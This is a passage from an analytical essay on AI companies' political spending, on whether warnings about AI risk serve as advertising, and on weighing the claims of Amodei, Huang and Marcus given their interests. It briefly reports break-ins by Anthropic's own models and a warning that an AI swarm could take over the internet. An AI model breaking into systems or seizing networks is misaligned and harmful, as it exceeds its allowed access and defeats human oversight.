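The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him. Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

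In November Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

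This spending fits Teachout's version of the capture argument better than Sacks's. OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against strict rules, and a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would be a form of capture. Anthropic and its chief executive spent money to support tighter rules, as Sacks's theory predicts, but people who sincerely believed in the danger would have done the same.

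### Warnings as advertising

Critics also say that talk of extinction advertises a powerful product, and that the company that warns the loudest looks the most responsible and therefore the safest supplier. Quartz said Amodei's January 2026 essay read partly as a positioning statement. Belsunces Gonçalves argues more broadly that venture capitalists who present their investments as a way of reducing existential risk can treat an extreme gamble as a moral duty and themselves as the right people to guide the future.

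Warnings about AI's dangers may work as advertising to investors, since Anthropic's warnings did not put them off its shares, but they have worked badly on voters and governments. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike AI systems that their makers say will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The government banned two of Anthropic's models for 18 days because it thought they were dangerous. A company that only wanted to advertise could boast about its models' abilities and call the risks manageable, as Meta's and Nvidia's leaders did.

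### The sceptics' audience

Sceptics also have something to gain. Some sell books and newsletters to readers who distrust the AI industry, which makes it hard for them to say the industry was right. Others promote a competing method, as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever did when they raised money for their companies.

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and later gave their newsletter the same name. Their reputations are therefore tied to the thesis, but their financial interest is small next to that of a company with data centres to pay for. The thesis is mainly about how slowly people adopt AI, so it allows for fast progress in the models.

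Each manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared gives people like its writers an important role, so the writers have an interest in its claims that has little to do with money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticises laboratories for not taking the dangers of AI seriously and wants global controls, which would need experts like its own. Andreessen's heroes are entrepreneurs, and DAIR wants researchers to work with marginalised communities, as it does.

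### How to weigh an interested claim

A person can gain from a claim that is true, so an interest does not refute it. The useful question is how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if true / chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If it comes from a salesman who would make it 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, hearing it raises the listener's estimate only to 21%. If it comes from someone the claim would hurt, who would make it 30% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it is false, the estimate rises to 71%.

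Statements that go against the speaker's interest are informative because the speaker has little to gain by making them. Acts that cost the speaker money are also informative, because people rarely give up money for something they do not believe. Others can later check a prediction that has a date and a clear test, and a speaker's record of such predictions shows how far to trust the next one.

### Amodei, Huang and Marcus

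Amodei has said and done several things against his own interest. In January he wrote, in a passage Axios quoted, that the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments was "actually AI companies themselves". Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. The step most against his interest was delaying Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks, though the shares rose that morning. Other parts of his programme, such as cutting off China's supply of chips, would help his company, so his word alone is a weaker reason to trust them.

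His predictions have been roughly right about direction and less reliable about dates. He was late on code, about right on cyber misuse and wrong about how soon a Chinese model would come close. His warning that an AI swarm could take over the internet by September 2027 is hard to test. He said only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen.

Huang said that scaling was continuing, that export controls had failed and that the dangers of AI were overblown. Each claim helped Nvidia sell chips, so he would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Still, his record on demand is good. In November 2024 he told investors that companies would find new uses for computing power, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026.

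His record on China is worse. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, then said within a day that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. His resignation a year later, after the Megaspeed scandal, is another reason to be cautious about his statements on chip exports. He gave no date or test for his view that the risks are overblown, so we have only his word for it, and the summer's break-ins are evidence against it.

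Gary Marcus is the best-known sceptic. He writes books and a newsletter, and has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit logical rules, so he would be vindicated if pure scaling failed. Signing the 2023 pause letter went slightly against that interest, because it put him beside people who thought AI was becoming too powerful. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was badly wrong about the pace of progress. His predictions in early 2024 were better: GPT-5 would either not appear that year or disappoint, and several companies would reach GPT-4's level and cut their prices.

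In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. A panel of judges will decide the bet.
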